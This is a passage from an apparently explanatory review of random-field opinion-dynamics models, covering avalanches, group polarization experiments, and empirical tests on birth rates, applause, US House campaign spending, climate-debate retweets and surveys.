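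Thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 correspond to biases spread evenly from −K to +K. Their density f is 1/(2K), so 2Kf = 1. Granovetter's crowd is therefore at the critical point, where each new rioter brings in one more on average, so one missing person can stop the riot. With a denser cluster of thresholds, a single gap would matter less.

The example also assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the second crowd, one person with a threshold of 2 might join by mistake after the first window breaks, and the riot would then spread as it did in the first crowd.

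Granovetter's basic version doesn't let people leave the riot, so it covers only half of a hysteresis loop. This makes no difference while the pressure rises steadily, because if all influence is positive, each switch to yes encourages more, and nobody has a reason to switch back until the pressure falls.

### Avalanches

A smooth curve of average opinion is made up of many small steps. As the pressure slowly rises, one person switches, which may lead a second to switch, who may lead a third. Sethna and colleagues call such a chain an avalanche. In a magnet, avalanches produce a crackling signal that experimenters can record.

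The mean-field equation gives the average size of an avalanche. When one person switches from no to yes, m rises by 2/N and the pull on everyone else rises by 2K/N. The density of biases at the margin is f, so the switch converts N × f × 2K/N = 2Kf more people on average. Each of them converts another 2Kf, so the average avalanche involves 1/(1 − 2Kf) people, the same multiplier as before. With K = s, each person who responds directly to the pressure leads about four others to switch, so imitation makes opinion move about five times as fast at the centre.

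When 2Kf reaches 1, avalanches have no typical size. Sethna and colleagues derived the probability that one involves exactly k people, which at this point is

k^(k−2) e^(−k)/(k − 1)!

About 37 per cent of first switches bring in nobody else, but about 8 per cent of avalanches involve a hundred people or more. For large k, the probability of an avalanche of k people falls as k^(−3/2), so an avalanche of 1,000 people is about a thousandth as likely as one of 10. Large avalanches need no larger trigger than small ones. In a simulated cubic grid of 216,000 sites close to its critical point, the probability fell as about k^(−1.7) instead.

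Sethna and colleagues also proved a result they call return-point memory. If pressure towards yes rises to some level, falls part of the way back and then returns to that level, every person makes the same choice as they did the first time. For example, if a government withdraws part of a subsidy and later restores it in full, the same households return to the subsidised option.

The proof compares two populations with the same biases. Suppose that everyone who says yes in the second population also says yes in the first, and that the pressure towards yes is never lower in the first. Then nobody in the first population can be the first to say no while their counterpart says yes, because their contacts and the pressure favour yes at least as much. The proof then compares the real path of pressure with two that rise steadily, one always just above it and one just below. By the same rule, all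 three paths must lead to the same state. The proof requires zero temperature, slow changes in pressure and positive influence between people, but the influence need not be mutual. It fails if even one person sometimes acts against the combined pull of their bias, their contacts and the outside pressure.

### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

In 2005, Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for signs of imitation in the speed at which whole populations change. They could not observe anyone's biases, so they needed a prediction that does not depend on them. The model provides one near its critical point. For normally distributed biases and small m, the mean-field equation becomes

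H ≈ (K* − K)m + 0.26K*m³

where K* is the critical value, 1.25s. At the centre the first term dominates, so the rate at which m changes with H peaks at a height proportional to 1/(K* − K). The peak ends roughly where the second term catches up with the first. This happens when m² is proportional to K* − K, and therefore when H is proportional to (K* − K)^(3/2). Combining the two results, the height of the peak varies as its width to the power −2/3.

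Without imitation, a population whose biases are less spread out changes faster over a shorter period, and the height of the peak in its rate of change varies as the peak's width to the power −1. A peak one-eighth as wide is then eight times as high, whereas close to the critical point it is only four times as high. If the outside pressure changed at different speeds in different countries, the exponent would also be −1, so such differences alone could not produce the predicted effect.

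Michard and Bouchaud collected three sets of data. For each case, they rescaled the total change to the same size, calculated the rate of change and fitted it with a bell curve plus a constant background.

| Data | Cases | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| End of applause at concerts | 17 of 22 recordings | −0.64 ± 0.07 |

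The outside pressure on birth rates includes birth control and education, while the pressure on mobile phone use includes prices and technology. West Germany's birth rate fell sharply over a short period, while Portugal's declined slowly. Germany also had the sharpest rise in mobile phones. (The paper's abstract and conclusion swap the figures for birth rates and phones.)

Applause is the closest of the three to an experiment. The recordings come from two audiences of about 1,000 people in the same Paris studio, each hearing 11 performances. A person's bias is how long they would clap alone, the outside pressure is the time that has passed, and everyone can hear the average. Some applause faded over more than 10 seconds. Two endings took less than about a second, which was too short to measure exactly, and Michard and Bouchaud interpret these as the jump predicted for strong imitation.

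All three exponents are close to −2/3, and the last two are about five standard errors from −1. But the phone estimate is based on five points, and Michard and Bouchaud write that the agreement of each example is "perhaps not particularly impressive". They rely on the three results being consistent with one another. Bouchaud later added a fourth, an exponent of −0.55 ± 0.16 for soap sales in a Swiss online supermarket, also compatible with −2/3. Crime rates varied too little between US states for a test. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) presents the relation as observed in data, but it cites only Michard and Bouchaud's own evidence.

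Their data processing allows another explanation. Once the total change is the same in every case, a bell curve containing all of it would have a height inversely proportional to its width, with or without imitation. An exponent of −2/3 therefore means narrower peaks contain a smaller share of the total change. The model predicts this, because slow change continues on both sides of the peak. A steady trend with some other cause would also put change outside the peak, and in a short, noisy series the fit may not separate the two reliably.

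Avalanches would be more direct evidence for Michard and Bouchaud's interpretation. If it is right, detailed records of a rapid change should show bursts of many sizes. Over the whole change, including periods away from the critical point, the number of large bursts should fall as their size to the power −9/4. Annual birth rates and monthly phone totals are too coarse to show this. Another possible test is an open-air concert, where the exponent should move closer to −1 because people mainly hear those near them.

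### Very long waits and doubtful rules

All these results describe what happens if the pressure changes slowly but keeps changing. If it stops while the population is in a metastable state, the population has to wait for noise to bring about the better one, and that wait grows exponentially with its size. Bouchaud's formula for identical people also shows the effect of pressure. The wait is proportional to

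e^(AN(1 − H/K))

where A is a constant and H is the pressure towards the better answer. Pressure shortens the wait, but only by reducing the exponent. A population of 200 under a pressure of K/2 waits roughly as long as a population of 100 under almost none. For a country, the wait is effectively infinite until H is very close to K.

Bouchaud's example is solar heating that would benefit everyone if enough people installed it, although he concedes that people can't easily switch back and forth between solar panels and oil. Besides making the panels cheaper, he suggests using advertising to get people to switch together, or reducing the number of people who directly influence one another. A subsidy or a legal requirement in a few places might also be enough. Where people respond mostly to their neighbours, the new choice can spread outwards from those places, and the social pressure that had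 prevented the change then encourages it.

Bouchaud also doubts the decision rules in such models. The logit rule with mutual influence satisfies detailed balance, the physicists' name for the loop condition that Galam tested on contrarians. Detailed balance makes the long-run behaviour easy to calculate, but Bouchaud thinks it rarely holds among interacting people. Without it, a group can keep circulating through the same states, and in some physical systems this circulation greatly shortens the time to equilibrium. The exponential wait may therefore be partly a result of the rule, though how much so in social models is an open question.

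This doubt applies less to the zero-temperature results, because the equation for m and the avalanches both require only that each person follows their own balance of pulls. Their weak point is timing. If people take a month to react to news and conditions change every week, opinion never catches up with the pressure. The delay turns a jump into a gradual slide, and can by itself make opinion follow different paths up and down. Bouchaud proposes adding a reaction time to the equation, and perhaps a response to recent trends, since people may notice how fast others are changing as well as how many have changed.

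### When members come and go

Turnover changes the random field. Each member's bias is still fixed, but newcomers bring different biases, and after enough replacements none of the original ones remain. The group's answer does not necessarily change.

For example, take a committee of ten who all talk to one another, with J = 1. Each member has a bias of 2 towards no, and all say no. Newcomers with a bias of 2 towards yes replace them one at a time, and each starts by saying yes. The nine no votes outweigh the newcomer's bias, so the newcomer switches to no before the next one arrives. After ten replacements, every member leans towards yes but still says no. A unanimous yes would score 65, compared with 25 for the unanimous no, but nobody switches because each member faces a net pull of 7 towards no.

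The result depends on how many people arrive at once. In a group of ten, four newcomers who arrive together give in to the six remaining members, but six newcomers convert the four who remain. If five arrive, they keep saying yes and the five remaining members keep saying no. The same total turnover can therefore preserve an answer that no member prefers, if newcomers arrive in small groups, or change it at the first replacement of members, if enough arrive together.

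Majority rule in random groups of three gives a simple illustration of continuous turnover in a large population. Suppose that after each round a share x of the population leaves, and the people who replace them say yes or no at random. If p is the share of yes before the round, the share afterwards is

p′ = (1 − x)(3p² − 2p³) + x/2

Near an even split, discussion multiplies a lead by 3/2, and replacing a fraction x of the population with evenly divided newcomers multiplies it by 1 − x. The lead grows only if the product exceeds 1, so a lasting majority is possible only for x below 1/3. Unanimity cannot last for any x above zero, because half the newcomers hold the other opinion.

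| Share replaced each round | Size of the lasting majority |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 20% | 85% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 33.3% or more | none |

Replacing a share x at random has the same effect on p as a share x/2 of contrarians, since both put the same number of people on the losing side after each discussion. The critical value for turnover is therefore 1/3, twice the 1/6 for contrarians.

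Newcomers who all arrive with the same answer act more like outside pressure. Suppose everyone says no at first and every newcomer says yes. The last term of the equation is then x instead of x/2. If x is above 1/9, the population eventually becomes unanimous for yes. If x is 10 per cent, yes rises only to one sixth and stays there. The original members are soon almost all gone and everyone who joins says yes on arrival, but discussion converts newcomers to no as fast as they come in. There is hysteresis here too, because once the population has gone over to yes, a large yes majority remains even if newcomers go back to choosing at random.

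*Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community* (Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues, 2007) models each person's opinion as a continuous value between 0 and 1. People tend to meet others who are close to them in opinion and affinity, and if two people have enough affinity, their opinions move closer. At regular intervals, some randomly chosen people leave and the same number arrive with opinions drawn at random from the whole range.

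In the closed version, with enough mixing, everyone ends up at 0.5. Turnover keeps the group from agreeing exactly. When turnover is slow, the standard deviation of opinions grows as the square root of the replacement rate. When turnover is fast, the standard deviation levels off at 0.28, the same as that of the newcomers' opinions. Turnover also makes it harder for a single group to form. According to the line that Carletti and colleagues fitted to their simulations, replacing one person per 200 meetings nearly quadruples the random mixing required.

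They then started everyone at the same opinion, which would never change in a closed population. With turnover, the average moved steadily to 0.5 wherever it started. If 2 people in 100 are replaced at a time, the distance from 0.5 halves after about 34 rounds of replacement. Two people who compromise leave their average unchanged, so the group's average gradually becomes that of the newcomers. Under majority rule, by contrast, newcomers who disagree with an established majority usually lose the vote in their discussion group, so the majority can persist after its original members have left.

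Carletti and colleagues note that models of both discrete and continuous opinions generally assume a fixed set of people. They consider this reasonable for a small group that settles its debate before anybody leaves, but less so for a large population, where agreement takes longer. Galam's grid simulations also keep the same people throughout. Some of his unbiased populations needed 750 rounds of discussion to agree, which would be more than 14 years if each round represented a week of ordinary conversation.

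## Does the model explain why discussion makes groups more extreme?

Galam and Moscovici first applied the random-field model to a much shorter process, in which a handful of people talk until they agree. Experiments had shown that such groups often settle on a position more extreme than the average of their members' initial views, although one might expect them to compromise. In his 2008 review, Galam asks why a group with no time limit ends up "most of the time at an extreme decision".

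Psychologists call this shift group polarization, using an older sense of the word in which a group can polarize without dividing. In *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) call any change in a group's average a choice shift, and use "group polarization" only for a shift in the direction the group already leaned.

### What the experiments found

The research began in 1961 with a master's thesis by Stoner, who found that groups accepted more risk than individuals. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni found a similar shift in attitudes. Their participants answered alone, discussed each question until they agreed on one position, and then answered alone again. They rated how far they agreed with statements about Charles de Gaulle in one experiment and about Americans in another. In a third, participants judged how favourable statements were to de Gaulle.

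*Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages, all on seven-point scales. The last two columns show how far each average lies from the neutral point toward the nearer end of the scale.

| Question | Scale | Before | After | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 30% | 39% |
| Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 20% | 36% |
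| Favourable statements | 1 to 7 | 5.53 | 5.91 | 51% | 64% |
| Unfavourable statements | 1 to 7 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 58% | 71% |

The groups became more extreme, but on average they did not reach an extreme. After discussion, their average view of de Gaulle was still closer to neutral than to full agreement. Galam's description of the puzzle therefore overstates the shift, unless many individual groups reached an extreme that doesn't show in these averages.

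The effect is well established. Lamm and colleagues found it in all ten published studies they reviewed. In the studies that checked, people who answered twice without a discussion did not shift, and the shift after a discussion often persisted when people then answered alone. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* summarises 11 further experiments, mostly in West Germany, on risk, probability estimates and negotiation. In 2004, Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch referred to hundreds of confirmations in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*.

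Discussion does not always make groups more extreme. Deffuant and colleagues describe a distinction between "warm" discussions, which are free and informal, and "cold" ones, which follow a protocol or take place in a formal setting. Warm discussions usually lead to extreme positions, while cold ones end near the initial average or even closer to neutral. The initial balance of opinion also matters. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which groups contained two opposing camps of similar size. The gap between the camps shrank greatly, while the groups' averages still shifted towards an extreme, but by a much smaller amount.

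### The explanation of 1991

Galam and Moscovici argued that the effect of adding up people's answers must be separated from the effect of the group. Adding up answers given in isolation cannot shift the average, so any shift must come from interaction. They linked polarization to interaction and to the differences between members, and they suspected that psychologists had been treating a whole class of phenomena as one.

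In 1997 Galam turned their explanation into three claims: interaction makes groups unanimous, opposed biases allow compromise, and less exchange makes compromise more likely. He argued that earlier theories had not convincingly connected individual choices to group choices, whereas in his model interaction alone produces polarization. He also hoped the model would suggest experiments, and several of its predictions are precise enough to test.

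In a group of four who all talk to one another, a lone dissenter gives in if their bias is weaker than 3J, where J is the coupling between members. If formal rules limit discussion and reduce J to less than a third of the bias, nobody changes their answer and the average stays where it was. This agrees with the cold discussions that ended near the initial average. It does not explain those that became more moderate, because in the model a group that starts from its members' own biases cannot lose its initial lead without some noise.

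Experimenters could also limit who talks to whom. In a group of three, everyone might talk to everyone, or the members might form a chain in which the two at the ends talk only to the one in the middle. In Galam's model, an initial majority has more power when everyone talks to everyone. Suppose two of three unbiased people say yes, and anyone facing a tie keeps their answer. If all three talk to each other, the dissenter always gives in. In a chain with the dissenter placed at random, the group ends at yes only seven times in nine, because a dissenter in the middle can convert the other two. If all three start on the same side, the model predicts no difference between the two arrangements, because there is no dissenter.

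In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated group polarization using language models as participants. Some instructions made the models discuss more without making the group's opinion more extreme.

The model can also be tested with a committed minority. In a group of four, one person always says yes, and the other three are unbiased and start by tossing coins. If those three reconsider one at a time in random order, all three should end at yes in 75 per cent of groups, compared with 50 per cent if the fourth person is unbiased too.

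The model's prediction about group size depends on whether J stays fixed as the group grows. The early experiments cannot settle this, since they usually used groups of four.

### Which way the group moves

An unbiased group in the model starts with no dominant attitude and picks its side at random, whereas groups in experiments usually move towards the side they already favoured. Galam acknowledged this tendency in 1997, when he wrote that groups move towards "the dominant pole of attitudes".

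A net bias solves this problem. Suppose that each group has four members drawn at random from a population that leans towards yes, and that everyone starts by following their own bias. If m is the average choice before discussion, the share who say yes is p = (1 + m)/2. As long as biases are weaker than 3J, a group with three or four yes votes ends at a unanimous yes, and a group with three or four no votes ends at a unanimous no. Groups that start two against two contribute zero on average, because they either stay split or are equally likely to go either way. The average after discussion is therefore

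m′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)⁴ = (3m − m³)/2

A small lead for either side grows by about half. If m is zero, it stays zero. The biases now determine which side leads, and discussion widens the lead.

We can compare the formula with Moscovici and Zavalloni's results by treating m as the fraction of the distance to the end of the scale, so that 30 per cent becomes m = 0.30. The predictions are close for a formula with no adjustable constants: it gives distances of 44, 30, 70 and 78 per cent after discussion, and the experiments found 39, 36, 64 and 71.

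However, the agreement is weak evidence for Galam's model, because any process in which majorities win over minorities would give similar averages. The formula also predicts the largest shift when m is about 0.58, but the largest of the four shifts followed the weakest initial leaning. Above all, this translation assumes that people hold only the two most extreme positions, although the participants had five other answers to choose from, and that every group ends at one of those extremes or evenly split. Counting how many groups ended at each point of the scale would test the model much better than the averages do.

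### Can a yes or no stand for a position on a scale?

Deffuant and colleagues consider the model's two-valued choice "a serious weakness". In experiments, researchers ask each person for a position on a graded scale, which Deffuant and colleagues describe as having 15 points, and measure how far that position moves. Nothing in the Ising model clearly corresponds to this position. Galam proposes taking the group's average at the end as each person's opinion. To be consistent, we would have to do the same at the beginning, but then everyone would agree before the discussion started, which contradicts the data.

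One possible reply is that, in Galam's 1997 model, people hold two-valued choices while they discuss and adopt the average, C/N, only after those choices have settled. The group therefore creates the graded position, and Galam does not need to assume that anyone held one before the discussion.

This reply works for the group but not for its members. Lamm and colleagues measure a group's extremity by its average position, which C/N gives both before and after discussion. But each person in the model starts at +1 or −1, already as extreme as possible, so adopting C/N can only leave them there or make them more moderate. Adopting C/N doesn't contribute to the group's shift either, because the average stays the same when everyone moves to it.

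In an example from Lamm and colleagues, four people hold positions of +5, +2, +1 and −2, and only the last one moves during the discussion, to 0. The group becomes more extreme, with its average rising from 1.5 to 2, even though its members become more moderate on average (their mean distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2). Lamm and colleagues suggest that much of the published effect comes from minorities moving towards majorities. In a two-valued model, this is the only way a group's average can become more extreme.

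*Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, distinguishes "homogenization", a fall in the variance of attitudes, from "polarization", a move of the average towards the nearer extreme. On a graded scale, either can happen without the other. The model cannot separate them because every choice is +1 or −1. The variance of such choices is always 1 − (C/N)², which falls whenever the average, C/N, becomes more extreme.

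The objection is strongest for groups whose members all start on the same side. In Galam's model such a group is already unanimous and cannot shift, but Myers and Bishop found in 1971 that discussion made individuals more extreme on questions where most people already leaned the same way. Earlier work by Kogan and Wallach, with less one-sided questions, had found no such increase, and Lamm and colleagues wanted a replication. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) uses this case, a discussion among people on the same side, to define group polarization. Galam's model may therefore explain how a majority wins over a minority, but not why people who already agree become more extreme.

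When positions can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, the result still depends on how the model scores agreement. Suppose four unbiased people all start at +0.3. Under Galam's product cᵢcⱼ, each can always raise the score by moving further in the shared direction, so all four go to +1. Under the economists' penalty for the distance between positions, they stay at +0.3. The shifts measured in experiments lie between these two results.

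In a model by Deffuant and colleagues, each person has a graded opinion and a degree of uncertainty, and uncertain people give more weight to distant opinions. For example, if a moderate at 0 with an uncertainty of 1.2 meets an extremist at 1 with an uncertainty of 0.05, the moderate moves a third of the way to the extremist, who hardly moves. The model reproduces the shift if people with extreme opinions are more certain, and there is some evidence that they are. But groups in this model often fail to agree, so Deffuant and colleagues added a rule that people empathise more with opinions on one side of their own than on the other. That rule sets the direction of the shift in advance, as a net bias does in Galam's model.

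### What the rival explanations predict

According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter that cites a 1986 review by Isenberg, two psychological explanations have held up over time. In persuasive arguments theory, groups become more extreme because members hear new reasons. In social comparison theory, they become more extreme because members want to match or exceed others in a direction that the culture values. In 1999 the sociologist Noah Friedkin proposed a third cause in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, that some members influence the discussion more than others. The explanations make different predictions in three situations.

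| Explanation | Everyone starts at the same mild position | People learn one another's positions but hear no arguments | Two equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galam's two-valued model | no shift | same effect as a discussion | one camp converts, or all adopt the midpoint |
| Persuasive arguments | shift, if members know different arguments | no shift | camps move closer |
| Social comparison | shift only if people want to be ahead of others | shift | camps move apart |
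| Unequal influence | no shift | shift, if some people count for more | camps move closer |

Persuasive arguments theory most easily explains why people who already agree become more extreme. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a proposal and one against, and each person's position is the difference, +1. If their arguments in favour are all different but they share the one against, after the discussion everyone knows six for and one against, and each position rises to +5. If all three started with the same arguments, their positions don't change. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) attributes this theory to Burnstein and Vinokur and notes that simulations by Maes and Flache support it. In Myers and Bishop's groups, 76 per cent of the arguments favoured the side that was already dominant.

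The experiments with two equal camps also support the persuasive-arguments explanation over social comparison, because the gap between the camps narrowed instead of widening. It narrowed less on popular topics, as we would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments. The narrowing is also consistent with Galam's model, in which the gap closes whether one camp adopts the other's view or everyone adopts the midpoint. Distinguishing these outcomes would require knowing how far each camp moved.

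The dispute over the two psychological theories is about whether arguments alone can explain the shift. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that people shift because they want to compare favourably with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that persuasive arguments alone are an adequate explanation.

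Galam's model contains no arguments, and his 1997 paper allows for people influencing one another without discussion. In the closest experiment to this, an old one by Sherif, people stated in one another's presence how far they thought a point of light had moved, and their judgements converged on middling values. The Macmillan chapter suggests that this result differed from group polarization because nobody discussed the question. Social comparison theory can also account for it, since no culture values a large or small movement of a light. Galam's model would have driven an unbiased group to one end of the scale.

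Repetition may also make groups more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their own views and how often they heard other people's. Stating a view repeatedly made people more extreme, especially when group members took up one another's arguments. Biases in Galam's model are fixed, so to include this effect the model would need biases that grow when people express them.

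Friedkin's explanation differs from the others because it allows a shift in either direction. Suppose three people stand at +1 and one at +3, so that the average is +1.5, and the group settles on a weighted average of these positions. The group settles at +2 if the person at +3 carries half the weight, but at +1.2 if that person carries only a tenth. Galam's model has no such differences in influence because it gives every pair the same coupling, so a leader's strong bias makes them harder to persuade but not more persuasive. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the initial positions, though, so it cannot explain why groups sometimes end up more extreme than any of their members were at first, as the Macmillan chapter notes.

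*Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) offers a newer explanation, in which people decide on one quantity but argue about another. For example, three people might want to bet 2, 5 and 8 on a team while debating how likely it is to win. If their estimates of that likelihood rise only as the square root of the bet, their positions in the debate are about 1.4, 2.2 and 2.8. The middle person is then closer to the boldest than to the most cautious, so those two form a majority and the group settles on a bet above the average.

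## How well does the model fit elections, online debates and artificial agents?

A laboratory experimenter can decide who talks to whom and record everyone's opinion before anybody speaks. Voters and social media users choose most of their contacts, and they have usually influenced one another for years before a researcher collects data. If two friends agree, one may have persuaded the other, which the random-field model describes with the coupling J. They may instead have similar biases because they live in the same town or read the same news. Or they may have become friends because they already agreed, which the model leaves out.

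### Influence or shared bias?

The economist Charles Manski analysed part of this difficulty in 1993 and named it the reflection problem. A group's average opinion consists of its members' opinions, so the two move together whether or not the average affects anyone, just as a person and their mirror image do.

For example, let yᵢ be person i's support for a local tax and xᵢ their income, both measured from the national average, and let ȳ and x̄ be the averages in their town. Suppose that people respond to their own income and, with half the weight, to the average support around them:

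yᵢ = xᵢ + ½ȳ

Averaging over the town gives ȳ = 2x̄, so yᵢ = xᵢ + x̄. The same equation can hold if nobody imitates anybody but living in a rich town raises support directly, perhaps because its public services are better. We could not distinguish these two cases using a survey of incomes and opinions, however large.

Yes-or-no choices are slightly easier to analyse. Brock and Durlauf showed that the S-shaped response in their model keeps ȳ from being proportional to x̄, which can reveal the coupling. But the method relies on the exact shape of the curve and fails if people in the same group share unmeasured biases.

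*Spatial correlations in vote statistics* (Borghesi and Bouchaud, 2018) analyses the results of French elections since 1992, which cover about 36,000 towns. The variance of turnout changed with town size about twice as fast as it would if people decided independently. Imitation could explain this if voters came in clusters of family and friends who all did the same thing, but a third of the clusters would need more than one member, which Borghesi and Bouchaud consider a lot. They prefer to explain it by a "cultural field", a local bias that people in the same area share. Nearby towns had similar turnout, and the similarity faded slowly with distance, disappearing at about 300 kilometres. In their model, this field spreads from place to place as people talk, so today's shared bias may result from past influence.

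Better data can separate the explanations. If a college assigns rooms by lottery, roommates who come to agree cannot have chosen one another for their opinions. If a campaign sends a leaflet to one person in each household and the others change their minds too, shared bias is an unlikely cause, because nothing else has changed for them. Tracking a network over time also helps, as it does with echo chambers, although a news story that reaches two friends a week apart can still make it look as if one persuaded the other. The studies of elections, Twitter and surveys described next have neither random assignment nor an intervention like the leaflet, so at best they can show that the model's equations describe the data, not that the fitted J measures influence.

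### Campaign spending in US House elections

Korbel, Dahdoul and Thurner (2025), in *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model*, treat an election as a contest between friends and campaigns. Each voter follows one of two campaigns, which gives them a bias of +h₊ or −h₋, and campaign spending measures the strength of these biases. If a share p of voters follows the first campaign and the pull of unanimous friends is 1, the average choice m satisfies

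m = p tanh[(m + h₊)/T] + (1 − p) tanh[(m − h₋)/T]

Here T is the temperature in physicists' units, twice the T used in earlier sections. If T is below 1 and both campaigns are weak, either party can hold a stable majority under the same spending. Korbel and colleagues interpret this hysteresis as the advantage of incumbents, the candidates who already hold the seat. With two equal camps, the hysteresis disappears when both campaigns exceed a critical strength:

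h_c = T artanh √(1 − T)

When spending rises above this point, each camp increasingly votes for its own campaign, which Korbel and colleagues call campaign polarization. Hysteresis occurs at lower spending.

The model was tested on 6,357 House races between 1980 and 2020, excluding races with significant third-party or independent candidates. The previous result in each district set p, and spending was adjusted for inflation. T and h_c were fitted to classify as many winners correctly as possible, which gave T = 0.922 and h_c = $1.83 million. In the fitted model, a challenger has to spend about $140,000 to win even if the incumbent spends nothing.

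Korbel and colleagues compared the random-field model with a model in which the candidate who spends more wins. The random-field model was more accurate. They acknowledge that the gain is small, though it is far too large to be due to chance. Incumbents usually spend more than their challengers, so both models mostly pick the same winner. The comparison leaves out the rule that the incumbent always wins, which would be a stronger rival. Incumbents may also win because they are better known or better candidates, rather than because friends influence each other's votes.

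Korbel and colleagues classified the same races they used to choose the parameters. They also fitted each decade separately and got between 83 and 85 per cent of winners right, but did not use one decade's parameters to predict the next. As an alternative, they tried a standard machine-learning classifier, which gave a higher critical spending of $2.68 million and got 80 per cent right on the full data.

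In the decade fits, the fall in temperature T and the rise in critical spending that Korbel and colleagues report appear to be the same change. Dividing the critical spending in dollars by the formula for h_c gives the spending that equals the pull of unanimous friends. This comes to about $6.9 million for the whole period and for every decade, to within 1 per cent, although average spending more than doubled.

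The paper's abstract describes friends' influence as negligible above the critical spending. At the fitted temperature, the equation gives a much milder result. When two equal campaigns each spend $1.83 million, only 64 per cent of each campaign's followers vote for it. Each campaign would have to spend about $9.4 million to raise that share to 95 per cent. Polarization also grows continuously through the critical point instead of jumping.

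The evidence for polarization is indirect, because the data contain votes and spending but not which campaign each voter followed. In evenly balanced districts where the candidates spent nearly the same amount, 39 per cent of races below the critical spending were close, compared with over 70 per cent of those above it. This agrees with the model, but donors also give more to races that they expect to be close. The number of close races in which both sides exceeded the critical spending rose sharply in 2018 and 2020, and either polarization or donors' preference for close races could explain the rise.

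### A year of climate debate on Twitter

House results give one outcome per district every two years. Achitouv and Chavalarias, with Vincent Lahoche, instead followed 165,400 Twitter accounts through 2022, using 32.1 million retweets about climate change. They divided the year into 50 three-week windows starting one week apart. In each window they placed every account on a scale according to whom it retweeted and who retweeted it, then reduced that position to +1 for pro-climate or −1 for climate denial. This loses little information because most accounts were close to one of two well-separated positions.

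Let u be the average opinion of an account's retweet contacts, weighted by the number of retweets, and c its own opinion in the current window. In one version of their model, the probability that the account is pro-climate in the next window is

1/(1 + e^(−b)), with b = h + βu + λc

This is the logit rule with an added term for persistence, the tendency to keep one's opinion whatever one's contacts think. Galam's model has no such term. Here λ measures persistence, the field h is a bias common to all accounts, and β is the coupling. The researchers fitted four versions week by week and compared their log-loss, a measure of prediction error.

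| Version | Parameters | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and coupling only | 2 | 0.1103 |
| Separate bias and coupling for each side | 4 | 0.1048 |
| Bias, coupling and persistence | 3 | 0.1056 |
| Persistence that grows with the number of retweets | 3 | 0.1034 |

The last version performed best and was the only one to reproduce how rarely well-connected accounts changed sides. Accounts with few retweets switched in up to about 3.5 per cent of weeks, while the best-connected accounts almost never switched. Leaving out persistence made the coupling look stronger than in the other versions. Most accounts have contacts who already agree with them, so an account that merely keeps its opinion appears to be following its contacts.

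The table compares four versions from the same family but omits simple inertia, where every account keeps its opinion with the same probability. About 2.5 per cent of accounts switched each week early in the year and 1.3 per cent in the summer. At these rates, inertia alone would give log-losses of about 0.117 and 0.069, respectively. The log-losses of the four versions lie between these figures, so it is unclear how much the contacts' opinions improve the predictions.

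The way the researchers measured opinion also favours the model. They derived both an account's opinion and its contacts' influence from the same retweet network. An account that starts retweeting different people will therefore tend to change its measured opinion and its contacts together, even if its owner's views have not changed. Consecutive windows also share two of their three weeks, which makes opinions look more persistent than they would in windows that did not overlap.

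The researchers then simulated the whole year, starting from the opinions in the first window, and obtained realistic changes in average opinion. But they gave the simulation the real network and newly fitted parameters every week, so it was not a forecast from early data. The simulation's printed formula also has e^(−2b) where the fit's has e^(−b), which may be only a misprint but would double every pull. An account with b = 2 has an 88 per cent chance of being pro-climate by the fit's formula and a 98 per cent chance by the simulation's.

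Between the first three months of the year and the summer, 77,400 new accounts joined the sample, 46,200 of them on the denial side, and average opinion moved from a pro-climate majority to near balance. New accounts that denied climate change were about half as likely to switch sides as new pro-climate accounts. Much of the shift could therefore have come from which accounts joined rather than from persuasion. Achitouv and Chavalarias make no causal claim about why well-connected accounts are so persistent.

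### Predicting individual answers in surveys

Galesic and Stein ran a stricter test in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017), because they measured biases separately and used parameters from one group to predict the answers of another. The first group was 80 students and tutors in a dormitory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who answered repeated surveys in 2008 and 2009. The other was 94 people across the United States, who answered four surveys in early 2016.

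In Galesic and Stein's model, each person has a probability λ of reconsidering between surveys, and then weighs the answers of three contacts against their own bias. For the students' views on presidential candidates, for example, the bias was their party preference and political orientation. The contacts get a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the bias gets 1 − α. There is almost no noise. Galesic and Stein tried three ways of following contacts: copying one at random, following the majority, or following a particular person such as a close friend or an expert. The majority version is close to Galam's 1997 model, except that three contacts who agree have no more influence than two out of three.

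They chose α and λ by predicting the students' October answers from their September ones. The weight on contacts was 0.88 for whether to vote, 0.82 for sport, 0.53 for eating fruit and vegetables and 0.38 for the choice of candidate. At 0.88, a majority of contacts outweighs even the strongest possible bias. But only about 6 per cent of students reconsidered whether to vote between surveys, and about 20 per cent reconsidered each of the other questions.

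Galesic and Stein then kept these parameters for the later surveys, and used their averages (α = 0.67 and λ = 0.17) for the second group without refitting. The table gives the typical error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The students' contacts are people whose phones were often close to theirs.

| Question | Copy a random contact | Follow the majority | Follow a friend or expert | Answer at random |
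|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: whether to vote | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
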